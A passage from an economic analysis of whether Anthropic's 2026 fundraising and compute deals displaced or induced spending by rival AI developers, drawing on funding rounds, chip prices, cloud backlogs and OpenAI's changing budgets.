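The fundraising that followed is more informative than the rush itself. OpenAI first closed on $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reports that the round had reached $15 billion by 12 November. A week later Anthropic sold more than five times as much.

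Investors had also become more cautious about the whole industry. *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) connects the disappointing round with sell-offs in the shares of Google, Amazon and Intel. This caution also hurt Anthropic. It had wanted a valuation of about $2 trillion but must have sold its shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, since they rose 17% on their first day to value the company at about $1.75 trillion. Yet it found buyers for $81 billion of shares, so general caution probably doesn't explain all of OpenAI's trouble raising money. Some investors may well have saved their money for Anthropic.

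OpenAI ended up about $15 billion short of its $30 billion target. If Anthropic's offering caused the entire shortfall, it displaced about 19 cents (15/81) of OpenAI's funding for each dollar it raised. The true figure is likely lower, since the sell-off and OpenAI's high asking price presumably contributed.

That limit applies only to the offering. If Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI might have gone public in 2026 and sold $50 billion of shares or more. If OpenAI waited because of competition from Anthropic, the delay displaced far more money in 2026 than the disappointing private round did, though OpenAI may raise much of it later.

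A company can also fall short in fundraising without cutting its spending. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March and was telling investors that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion. Missing out on $15 billion in November is unlikely to have changed its compute bill for 2026. It could easily affect 2027 or 2028, when the bills will be larger and OpenAI will have to raise money again.

### OpenAI's request to its investors in 2024

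OpenAI had tried to keep money away from its rivals before. In October 2024, while raising $6.6 billion, it asked investors not to fund Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Perplexity or Glean, according to Tong, Cai and Hu (2024), in *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI*. Fortune (2024), which credits the Financial Times with the story, interpreted the request as an attempt to make it harder for competitors to raise money.

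OpenAI's request that its investors not fund certain rivals suggests that it thought these backers would be hard to replace. If capital were easy to find, Anthropic could simply go to another investor. But the request also covered Perplexity and Glean, which make search tools and aren't frontier developers, so keeping money for model training away from rivals can't have been the only aim. OpenAI may also have worried that investors with a stake in a competitor would share its plans with that competitor. In *Will OpenAI's Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?*, Clark points out that venture investors used to routinely avoid funding direct competitors.

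OpenAI's request wasn't legally binding, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, asks investors to avoid funding rivals* (2024), and it didn't hold for long. Microsoft, which S&P Global (2024) lists as an investor in that round, later made a large investment in Anthropic.

A successful request could even have increased the industry's total funding. If OpenAI's backers had all refused to fund Anthropic, Anthropic would have had to raise money from investors who weren't already funding OpenAI. That money would have been less likely to come at OpenAI's expense.

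### Investors who fund both companies

People on both sides of the argument cite investors who own shares in several developers, either as proof that the companies compete for the same money or as proof that investors can afford them all. In *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, Mascarenhas compares these investors' approach to buying an index fund.

The overlap in investors is compatible with either view. Suppose a venture firm owns $1 billion of OpenAI and $1 billion of Anthropic. It may have originally planned to put the full $2 billion into OpenAI, in which case every dollar Anthropic received displaced a dollar for OpenAI. Or it may have raised the second billion because its own backers wanted to own both companies, so Anthropic's share displaced nothing. The firm's holdings are the same either way. To distinguish the two cases, we would need to know how much the firm had set aside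 for AI before Anthropic asked for money, and whether that amount changed afterwards.

AI companies with separate lists of investors may still depend on the same capital. Venture firms get much of their money from pension funds and university endowments, so two venture firms that never back the same company may both be drawing on one pension fund with a fixed budget for technology.

### Where the money would otherwise have gone

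Money that Anthropic takes from another company counts towards d only if that company would have spent it on frontier AI. Suppose 40 cents of each dollar Anthropic raises would otherwise have gone to other companies, and a quarter of that would have paid for other developers' compute. The contribution to d is then 10 cents.

An analyst can easily make this adjustment twice. If the analyst applies the elasticity rule only to the market for frontier AI funding, money that leaves property or government bonds already counts as extra supply in that market, so the displaced fraction needs no further reduction. The adjustment belongs only in a calculation that covers all companies raising money.

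The type of investor suggests where the money would otherwise have gone. An insurance company that lends at 5.75% with Broadcom's support would probably have bought other corporate bonds, only some of which fund data centres. A mutual fund might sell Microsoft shares to buy Anthropic's, but this takes no cash from Microsoft because another investor buys the Microsoft shares. A fund such as Abu Dhabi's MGX, which has backed OpenAI repeatedly, is much more likely to have put the money into another AI developer.

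Because Anthropic holds large unspent reserves, it can displace little rival funding per dollar it raises but much more rival spending per dollar it spends. If Anthropic raises $10 billion, it may cause its rivals to raise $2 billion less, or 20 cents per dollar. If Anthropic then spends only $1 billion of it in the first year, and the rivals spend the full $2 billion less, d (the fall in rivals' spending per dollar Anthropic spends) is 2 for that year. It would fall as Anthropic spent the rest. Rivals with reserves of their own would cut spending less sharply, but d could still be large.

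### How the answer changed over time

In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic was too small to affect the price of capital. Its first round was tiny compared with the total that technology companies raised that year. Jaan Tallinn, who led the round, had a longstanding interest in AI safety, and it is not at all clear that he would otherwise have given the money to OpenAI. Anthropic's fundraising therefore probably displaced almost no spending by its competitors.

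The case for scarcity is strongest in 2023 and 2024. Developers had begun to need billions of dollars, but they didn't yet have the revenue to attract ordinary lenders, and few investors could provide that much. During this period, Amazon invested its first $4 billion in Anthropic, and OpenAI asked its backers not to invest in rivals. If D and S were both about 1, Anthropic displaced half of what it raised. That figure is a guess, and it depends heavily on whether the cloud companies that backed Anthropic would otherwise have funded another developer or kept the money for their other businesses.

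Lenders and stock market investors joined in during 2025 and 2026, which made the supply of money much more responsive. With S at about 3 and D between 0.2 and 1, the rule gives a displaced fraction of 6% to 25%. The 19 cents from OpenAI's disappointing round falls inside that range. These figures cover only competition for capital. Anthropic could have displaced more by taking chips that its rivals had the money to buy.

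The last months of 2026 may be a poor guide to later years. Anthropic's costs are due to rise steeply while OpenAI is also seeking money. If lenders continue to demand 10% or more, and funds start to reach their limits on AI holdings, the next $80 billion that Anthropic raises could displace considerably more than the last $80 billion did.

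## Testing whether chips and data centres were scarce

Even a rival with plenty of money could have been unable to rent the chips it wanted because Anthropic had already rented them. If suppliers can't add chips for a year, a new customer pushes up the price, so total spending rises but the amount of computing doesn't. Whether Anthropic made the industry total larger can therefore depend on whether that total is measured in dollars or in compute.

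### Paying more for the same chips

Suppose AI developers rent 10 billion chip-hours a year at $2 each, where a chip-hour is the use of one chip for an hour. An entrant then rents 2 billion hours, and the price rises by 30% to $2.60. A few years later, suppliers have added 1.5 billion hours in response to the higher price, and the price has fallen to $2.10. The table compares these situations, leaving out all other growth.

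| | No entrant | Entrant, supply fixed | Entrant, after suppliers expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per chip-hour | $2.00 | $2.60 | $2.10 |
| Entrant's chip-hours (billion) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Others' chip-hours (billion) | 10 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Entrant's spending ($ billion) | 0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Others' spending ($ billion) | 20 | 20.8 | 19.95 |
| Total spending ($ billion) | 20 | 26 | 24.15 |
| Net effect per dollar the entrant spends | | $1.15 | $0.99 |
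| Net effect per chip-hour the entrant uses | | 0 | 0.75 |

While supply is fixed, the entrant can only use chip hours that other developers give up. Those developers cut their use by 20% but pay 30% more per hour, so they spend $0.8 billion more than before. In dollars, this looks like crowding in. The additional $6 billion in total spending is extra income for the owners of the chips.

Once suppliers expand, the entrant adds a lot of compute, but its net effect on spending is smaller than during the shortage. A large effect on spending can therefore indicate that an entrant has added very little compute.

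Long-term contracts weaken the price effect. If the other developers had already fixed a price of $2 for 6 billion of their 8 billion hours, they would spend $17.2 billion during the shortage, which is $2.8 billion less than without the entrant. Each dollar the entrant spent would then raise total industry spending by 46 cents instead of $1.15. Most large developers have such contracts or own their chips, so a 30% rise in the hourly price doesn't raise their bills by 30%.

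### Prices and waiting times in 2026

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that hourly prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% that year, the figure used in the example, and considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Anthropic accounts for only part of the rise, since OpenAI was also expanding quickly. Demand for models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek's, may have been surging too.

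Prices probably understate the shortage, because companies also rationed compute. In late March 2026, some of Claude's heaviest users were reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* reports that OpenAI scrapped its video model Sora, partly to free up compute, and set new daily limits for some subscribers. The head of one cloud company said customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026.

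Waiting times were long at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In an April letter to shareholders, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that the company's Trainium2 chips had largely sold out and that its newer Trainium3 chips nearly had. Customers had also reserved a significant part of the supply of Trainium4, which was still about 18 months from broad availability. *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reported that by October, customers had booked AWS's capacity for the rest of the year and most of the next.

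The cloud companies' profits are also consistent with a shortage. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue doubled from a year earlier to $30.71 billion and its operating income tripled to $11.12 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its profit margin rose from about 24% to 36%. Greater scale or cheaper chips may explain some of that rise, but it is what one would expect if customers were paying more for scarce capacity.

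Lennart Heim, who co-founded Epoch AI and used to lead compute research at a RAND centre, explained to Scientific American why supply responds so slowly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is wary of customers who ask for a hundred times more because it can't afford to build factories that then stand partly empty. Gas turbine makers are also cautious after a decade of flat demand. Memory manufacturers want to expand but don't have enough clean-room space. A developer that needs more compute within a few months therefore has to get most of it from chips that somebody else was using or expected to use.

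### Which users went without

As with capital, a chip counts towards d only if another frontier developer would otherwise have had it. If Anthropic outbids a video-generation company for a chip, total compute stays the same, but frontier developers as a group have more of it.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five main developers together used less than half of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic using perhaps 15–20% of the total. The world total is uncertain because it depends on how long chips take to install. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The median estimates that Epoch AI published in September for the five developers add up to 38% of the larger figure or 51% of the smaller one.

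If everyone else had given up chips in proportion to what they used, about a third of Anthropic's compute would have come from the other four frontier developers, and only about 12% from OpenAI. (These figures use the 16 million total.)

However, shares of existing chips can mislead in such a fast-growing market, because Anthropic mostly competes for new ones. Epoch AI's figures suggest that OpenAI's compute would roughly quadruple in 2026 while the world's tripled. In that case, OpenAI would get about 18% of the new chips that didn't go to Anthropic. If the other three grew at the world's pace, the four together would get about 41% of those chips.

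The actual fraction could be lower, because a shortage hurts some users much more than others. Google and Meta own most of their chips, and OpenAI has long-term contracts. Small companies that rent by the hour face the full price increase, so they were the most likely to cut back. Epoch AI notes that Google expected to give its cloud business about half of its machine-learning compute in 2025 and just over half in 2026. Anthropic's growth therefore hardly reduced the fraction left for Google DeepMind and Google's other internal uses, though Google might have kept more chips for itself without such a large customer.

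The fraction could also be higher. OpenAI was so short of compute that it dropped a product, and it rents from several of the same cloud companies as Anthropic, so it was an obvious candidate to take any large block of chips that Anthropic left free. Without Anthropic, many programmers who pay for Claude would probably have paid for OpenAI's coding tools instead, and OpenAI would have needed chips to serve them. Anthropic also took some capacity directly from a rival when it rented xAI's Colossus 1. A fraction of a third to a half seems reasonable for 2026, but nobody has published the customer lists and waiting lists needed to check it.

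The fraction will probably rise, because the compute outside the leading developers could run out quickly. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples each year while the world total triples, so their combined share grows by a third annually.

| Years from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined share of world compute | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

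If OpenAI and Anthropic together reached 80% of all compute and OpenAI kept its present lead, OpenAI would have about 70% of the compute that Anthropic didn't have. Anthropic would then find it very hard to get more chips without taking them from OpenAI. The two companies would run out of room to grow sooner if Google, Meta and SpaceXAI grew as quickly, since all five together would reach 100% in a little over three years.

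Epoch AI warns that other customers have already claimed much of this headroom in long-term contracts. But while it lasts, OpenAI and Anthropic can keep growing without any speed-up in chip production. After that, quadrupling their compute each year would require the industry to more than double its capex annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

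### Amazon's chips and building plans

Higher prices and longer waits are signs of a short-run shortage. Over several years, suppliers can add factories, power plants and data centres, so a new customer doesn't have to take capacity from anyone. New chip factories and power contracts are signs of this long-run response, especially if suppliers wouldn't have wanted them without the new customer.

Amazon's Trainium chips are the strongest example of this in Anthropic's case. In October 2025 Amazon announced it had launched Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for building and running Claude. Almost all AI had run on Nvidia's chips until then, and switching is risky for customers. Amazon's CEO, Andy Jassy, told investors that Anthropic's work on Rainier "builds increasing credibility for Trainium", as quoted in The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium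 AI Accelerators*.

Other customers followed, including OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Amazon announced that OpenAI had committed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027. If OpenAI wanted these chips on top of its other plans, and Anthropic's example helped persuade it to use them, then Anthropic helped OpenAI expand its capacity, which raises r.

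But OpenAI may be using Trainium in place of Nvidia chips it would otherwise have rented, and that could lower its spending. Jassy claims Trainium2 gives about 30% more performance per dollar than comparable Nvidia-style processors. If customers get the whole benefit, the same computing costs about 23% less. By helping to establish a cheaper chip, Anthropic could have increased the world's compute while reducing what its rivals paid for theirs.

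Amazon announced spending plans both before and after its large deal with Anthropic in April 2026, which allows a rough test of whether it built more because of Anthropic. In October 2025, Jassy had already said that Amazon would double its power capacity by the end of 2027, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*. In February 2026, Amazon announced $200 billion of capital spending for the year, up from $128 billion in 2025. It raised the plan to $220 billion in July, but *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Jassy gave the higher cost of memory chips as the main reason. Much of the $20 billion increase therefore paid for more expensive parts, as in the example with fixed supply.

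There is no clear sign that the April deal made Amazon build more in 2026. However, a builder that works closely with a customer doesn't wait for the final contract before planning for its demand. Amazon had been Anthropic's investor and supplier for years, and could have included Anthropic's expected growth in the plans it announced in October and February.

Jassy's letter gives this reading some support. He wrote that Amazon was not spending about $200 billion "on a hunch" and that customers had already committed to use a substantial portion of what it would build. He cited an OpenAI commitment of more than $100 billion and said Amazon had completed or was negotiating several other unannounced agreements. He also wrote that Amazon pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can charge customers for them. Much of any building that the April deal caused would therefore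 appear in the accounts for 2027 or later.

The deal covers up to five gigawatts of Trainium capacity, which is large even for Amazon. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power in 2025, so at that pace it would need about 15 months to build enough for Anthropic alone. Amazon would have to build faster or give other customers less, and Jassy had said that even $220 billion wouldn't meet all the demand in 2026. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that on the October 2026 earnings call, Amazon kept its plan for the year but said its capital spending would rise significantly in 2027.

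### Google's TPUs and its backlog

A cloud company's backlog is contracted revenue that it hasn't yet earned. Google Cloud's backlog roughly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 to more than $460 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*, which summarises a report by The Information, says that Anthropic's commitment made up more than 40% of that backlog. The payments start in 2027 under an agreement for five gigawatts of capacity.

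Anthropic's prospectus later gave a smaller figure for Google. Sean reported that Anthropic has guaranteed Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, while Amazon is due at least $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. The $200 billion may include payments that aren't guaranteed. Even $121.3 billion would be about 26% of Google's backlog and roughly half of the increase in that quarter.

AWS depends less on Anthropic. Its backlog grew from $200 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (S&P Global, 2025) to $578 billion a year later. Anthropic's guaranteed payments would account for about 29% of that increase if they were all new.

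A backlog shows who has reserved capacity, not how much the company decided to build. Suppose Google planned to build ten gigawatts and sell them to a hundred customers. If Anthropic reserves half, the backlog jumps because Google has signed the contract early, but Google might still build the same ten gigawatts.

Google's efforts to find data centre space for its chips are better evidence that Anthropic increased supply. By July 2026, Google had agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it doesn't own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) describes these guarantees as Google's way of selling TPUs. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom has also arranged $42 billion of notes to pay Anthropic's chip rent.

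If equally good customers had been waiting to buy the same TPUs on ordinary terms, neither supplier would have needed to take on so much risk. Some of these chips may therefore not have been made without Anthropic. Alternatively, Google may have been short of buildings rather than customers, and used the guarantees to win space that would otherwise have held Nvidia chips. In that case, Anthropic's TPUs displaced other hardware, and the world's compute grew by less than those TPUs provide. TSMC's limited manufacturing capacity has a similar effect, because a customer who switches from Nvidia to another design may still need the same factories.

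### Would the clouds have built anyway?

Some people think the cloud companies' spending determined how much compute there would be, and that Anthropic's money only determined how much of it Anthropic got. Google and Amazon were planning data centres for 2027 and 2028 before they knew exactly who would use them. If Anthropic hadn't appeared, they would have rented the space to OpenAI or to thousands of ordinary businesses.

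Managers' statements from before the 2026 deals give this view a good deal of support. In October 2025, Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, expected demand to exceed supply through 2026 and promised a significant increase in capex, according to Cloud Wars. TSMC announced in January 2026, before most of that spring's surge in Anthropic's revenue, that it would spend up to $56 billion that year to expand.

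Cloud providers were also building for many other customers. Amazon (2026) listed new agreements with OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and more than a dozen others in its third-quarter results. Its purchases of property and equipment had risen by $94.8 billion in a year, more than four times Anthropic's compute bill for the same twelve months. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Jassy expects six to eight models to be able to handle nearly all workloads within two or three years, so he is evidently building for more than one developer.

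A company can have many reasons to build and still build more because of one large customer. The largest sites usually have a particular developer lined up well before the late stages of construction, as Rainier did. Smaller clusters used for inference are easier to rent to another customer. The claim that cloud companies were building anyway is therefore more convincing for ordinary cloud capacity than for Anthropic's largest sites.

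Contracts also matter more when builders are running short of cash. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion on capital projects, or 121% of the cash its operations brought in (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It sold shares and borrowed heavily in the same quarter. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was negative $42.4 billion over twelve months. Managers in that position have to persuade investors that each additional data centre will earn money, which is much easier when a customer must pay whether or not it uses the building.

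During 2026, most of the compute that Anthropic added at short notice came from other users, and perhaps a third to a half of it came from other frontier developers. The share taken from other frontier developers should be lower over several years, because suppliers have time to build more capacity. For example, Amazon and Google have agreed to provide Anthropic with up to ten gigawatts. Suppose they would have built six gigawatts of that without Anthropic, and other frontier developers would have used 40% of the six. Anthropic would then displace 2.4 gigawatts of its rivals' compute, or 24% of the ten. If Amazon and Google would have built all ten anyway, the figure would be 40%.

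The assumption about the six gigawatts is a guess, and evidence from the next two years could improve it. Amazon set its goal of doubling power capacity by the end of 2027 before the April deal. If Amazon signs power contracts that take it well past that goal, and the extra sites are mainly for Anthropic, the case for a long-run increase will be much stronger. If Amazon only just reaches the goal while Anthropic takes a growing share of the capacity, Anthropic probably affected who got the chips more than how many there were.

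## Testing whether rivals spent more because of Anthropic

Shortages of money and chips mainly affect d, the spending that Anthropic displaced. To estimate r, the spending it induced, an analyst has to find rivals that decided to spend more because of Anthropic. Rivals have spent more, but they might have done so anyway, so the analyst has to explain the increase as well as measure it.

### What would count as evidence

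Suppose OpenAI's directors approve an extra $10 billion for compute on 1 June and cite Anthropic's latest contract in the minutes as the reason. Suppose also that they don't cut any other project's budget, and that OpenAI's forecast of its own demand hasn't changed since May. That would be strong evidence that Anthropic caused $10 billion of additional spending.

The example meets four conditions. The decision has a date, so anyone can check that it came after Anthropic's action. Someone recorded a reason for it. The total budget rose, rather than money or chips moving between projects. No other explanation fits the increase better. A decision that doesn't raise the total adds nothing to r, even if Anthropic clearly caused it.

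Companies rarely publish minutes like these. Executives' remarks are weaker evidence, because an executive may exaggerate the threat from a competitor to hurry staff or downplay it to reassure investors. Lawsuits sometimes make franker documents public. One place to look for budget discussions that name Anthropic is the record of the 2026 trial in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

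The standard is strict enough that a rival can fail it even if r isn't zero, because a company may react to a competitor through dozens of small choices that nobody writes down.

### OpenAI's changing plans

OpenAI's long-range spending plans seem to show a company that cut back sharply and then changed its mind while Anthropic was growing.

| Date of the figure | Amount ($ billion) | Years | Items |
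|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,400 | 2025–2033 | AI infrastructure |
| February 2026 | about 600 | To 2030 | Compute |
| Before August 2026 | 665 | To 2030 | Compute |
| July 2026 | about 750 | To 2030 | Compute |
| July 2026, investor presentation | about 856 | 2026–2030 | Compute and infrastructure |

*6000亿美元→7500亿美元 OpenAI被曝大幅提高算力支出预测* (史, 2026) reports that Altman gave the $1.4 trillion figure in a livestream. The $600 billion figure comes from *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026). Futurism called the lower figure a massive downshift and linked it to investors' unease about how a company with $13 billion in revenue could pay for $1.4 trillion in commitments.

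The downshift may not have happened, because OpenAI could have given investors both figures without changing its plans. As 史 points out, the $1.4 trillion covered a longer period and more than compute. Suppose OpenAI spent $17 billion in 2025 and then $600 billion from 2026 to 2030. To reach $1.4 trillion by 2033, it would have to spend another $783 billion in three years, or $261 billion a year. If its spending started at $50 billion in 2026 and grew at a constant rate to total $600 billion by 2030, it would reach about $220 billion in the final year. Growth of 9% a year after that would be enough to reach $1.4 trillion by 2033.

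The later rise is more likely to be real, but its size is uncertain. The best-matched pair of figures, $600 billion and $750 billion, gives an increase of 25%. However, 龙, in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, compares the $750 billion with an earlier forecast of $665 billion, which makes the increase only 13%. Stan (2026) reports the $856 billion figure in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, but warns that it may include items that the February figure left out. The two July figures differ by $106 billion, so a change of definition could produce a gap almost as large as the $150 billion increase. 吕 also gives the end of 2029 as the date for the $750 billion, and spending the same sum in one year fewer would make the increase larger.

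The reported reasons for the July increase are that OpenAI had signed new contracts with cloud companies and was putting more effort into its own data centres. It was doing the latter because Stargate, a planned joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and Middle Eastern investors to build up to $500 billion of data centres, had made little progress. OpenAI had just announced a $20 billion site in Georgia, the first whose design and development it would lead. If OpenAI pays for buildings that its Stargate partners would otherwise have paid for, its own budget rises without increasing the industry's total spending.

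There is also some evidence of a competitive motive. Hess (2026) reports in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* that the increase was meant to give OpenAI's models an edge at a time of intense competition for compute. But an edge over Google would be as useful as one over Anthropic, so this doesn't show that OpenAI spent more because of Anthropic.

OpenAI had also promised most of the money before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026. The investor Tunguz counted $1.15 trillion of OpenAI commitments between 2025 and 2035, including $300 billion to Oracle and $38 billion to Amazon. In 2025 OpenAI also promised Microsoft an extra $250 billion. These three contracts total $588 billion, although some of the payments fall after 2030. OpenAI can't have signed them in response to Anthropic's success in 2026. It could have been responding to something Anthropic did earlier,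 but Anthropic was then a much smaller company, with a compute bill less than half of OpenAI's.

### Alarm at OpenAI

In early December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Goldman (2025) described this as an alarm over Google's comeback with its Gemini 3 model and an increasingly fierce race with rivals including Anthropic and Meta. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that Altman was redirecting internal resources to ChatGPT and had asked staff to delay other work, such as advertising and autonomous AI agents.

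The delay to agents suggests that Altman was not mainly worried about Anthropic, because Anthropic's most successful product, Claude Code, is an agent that writes and edits software. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called the code red "a way of forcing company focus" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*). So the code red was largely a response to Google, and it moved resources around without adding any.

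By March 2026 OpenAI was clearly worried about Anthropic. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI must not be "distracted by side quests", Quartz reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's leaders were choosing which projects to cut to concentrate on coding and business customers. Current and former employees said that managers had often moved computing resources between teams at the last minute, according to CTech's *"Code red": OpenAI rethinks its all-things-AI strategy*.

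A week or so later, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue its video app, Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) links the decision to increased competition from Anthropic and Google. Asplund's *Why Sora failed* says OpenAI moved Sora's chips to coding and business products to compete with Claude Code. Inc. also describes the closure as a decision about where to use scarce chips.

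This is the clearest case of Anthropic changing what a rival did with its compute, but it adds nothing to r. The chips that had made videos now ran coding tools, and OpenAI's bill stayed the same. OpenAI might even have spent more if it had kept Sora and rented more chips for coding. Closing Sora could still lead to more spending later. Business customers pay premium prices for coding work, as Kim notes in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, so the same chips may now earn OpenAI more money to rent others.

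In April OpenAI sent some investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, up from 0.6 the year before, and planned to reach about 30 by 2030. It estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and would have seven or eight by the end of 2027. "That gap matters because compute is now a product constraint," OpenAI wrote, according to Ghaffary's *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic*. Amodei had recently described some competitors as "YOLO-ing", meaning they were spending recklessly. OpenAI replied in the memo that Anthropic's caution looked more like a failure to foresee demand.

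The memo is good evidence that OpenAI saw compute as a way to beat Anthropic. But OpenAI was defending its existing plan to investors who had heard critics call it too expensive, and Anthropic's trouble keeping its services online gave OpenAI a convenient argument for the plan. OpenAI also believed its lead was growing, and a company that believes this doesn't need to buy extra compute to stay ahead.

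That lead looked less secure by September. 龙 reports that Anthropic had signed contracts for at least 14.8 gigawatts in 11 months, in addition to the one or two it already had. OpenAI raised its forecast during the same period, which is consistent with it responding to Anthropic, but also with both companies responding to the same customers. Kim cites data from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, showing that use had grown fifteenfold in a year.

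Anthropic may also have been responding to OpenAI. In December 2025 Anthropic planned to spend $180 billion on rented servers by the end of 2029, and nine months later its contracts came to $517 billion over about a decade. OpenAI had more capacity and a larger plan throughout. If Anthropic was catching up, similar movements in the two companies' budgets would be evidence that OpenAI led Anthropic to spend more. Such spending is not part of r when Anthropic is the entrant.

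### Google and Meta

Google's spending is hard to interpret because Google both supplies Anthropic and competes with it. DIGITIMES, the outlet that published Hess's article, reported in July 2026 that Google had raised its capex outlook because demand for compute still exceeded supply. Part of that demand came from Anthropic. But the chips Google rents to Anthropic are already counted in Anthropic's compute bill, so only extra chips for Google's own models could count towards r.

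Google planned to give its cloud business a slightly larger share of its machine-learning compute in 2026. If Google had been preparing to outspend Anthropic, one would expect it to increase the share for its own models instead. The amount for those models still grew because Google had more compute overall, but Google had many reasons besides Anthropic to increase it. For example, OpenAI threatened Google's search business more directly than Anthropic did. Google also gains when Anthropic does well, because it owns part of the company and rents compute to it.

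Google's building plans had outgrown its cash flow, so the rent could also add to r if it helped Google pay for chips that Google DeepMind uses. To test this, an analyst would need to know how Google allocates its chips internally.

Meta has less reason to react. It earns most of its money from advertising, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and programmers. They do compete for researchers, and perhaps for a much larger market if AI replaces many existing products. That competition could justify more spending, but Meta would have nearly as much reason to spend if its only rivals were OpenAI and Google. Unless someone finds a dated decision by either company that names Anthropic, their incentives are the best guide, and these suggest a small response.

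### What OpenAI could afford

A rival that wants to respond to Anthropic by spending more also needs the money to do so. Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the spring of 2026, so Anthropic's growth might have left OpenAI with less to spend. The table compares their annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year.

| Date | OpenAI ($ billion) | Anthropic ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
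| End of 2025 | over 20 | 9 |
| February 2026 | about 25 | |
| Early April 2026 | | over 30 |
| July–August 2026 | over 40 | 65 |
| End of November 2026 | about 50 | |

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's sales had hardly grown in two months and were about 20% below its target. Actual third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion at Anthropic and $10 billion at OpenAI.

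Part of that $7 billion gap exists because the two companies record sales through cloud companies differently, as 吕 notes. If a cloud company sells $100 of access to a model and keeps $20, the developer can record either $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, or just $80 of revenue. If 40% of Anthropic's sales went through clouds that kept a fifth, for example, switching from the larger figure to the smaller one would reduce its quarterly revenue by $1.4 billion, which would still leave it well ahead.

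OpenAI spent more than it had planned even after falling behind Anthropic. The next table compares its forecasts from early 2026, as given by 史, with those in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) and in 杨's summary of that report, *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (2026). Cash burn is the amount by which a company's payments exceed the money coming in, so revenue plus burn roughly equals what OpenAI pays out.

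| | Early 2026 forecast ($ billion) | December 2026 forecast ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2026 | 30 | 35 |
| Cash burn, 2026 | 25 | 45 |
| Revenue plus burn, 2026 | 55 | 80 |
| Cash burn, 2027 | 57 | 40 |

OpenAI's payments for 2026 therefore came out about $25 billion above the earlier forecast. This is the best sign that one of Anthropic's rivals increased its total spending rather than moving chips between projects. Compute contracts were a main cause, but 杨 also lists hardware development, including a custom chip and a consumer device, so only part of the $25 billion was for compute.

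OpenAI's combined cash burn for the two years rose only from $82 billion to $85 billion, so it evidently expects customers to pay for the additional spending soon. That depends on revenue tripling to about $105 billion in 2027, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. That forecast looks optimistic, since sales were flat in October and November.

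In the short run, OpenAI can spend much more than its customers pay. It had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, and a source told Forlini in December that it had $130 billion. If sales were $12.5 billion a year below target, the shortfall would be about $1 billion a month, which wouldn't force OpenAI to cancel much compute. A shortfall that lasted through 2027 could force it to cancel more, particularly if it also discouraged investors.

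### New customers or OpenAI's customers

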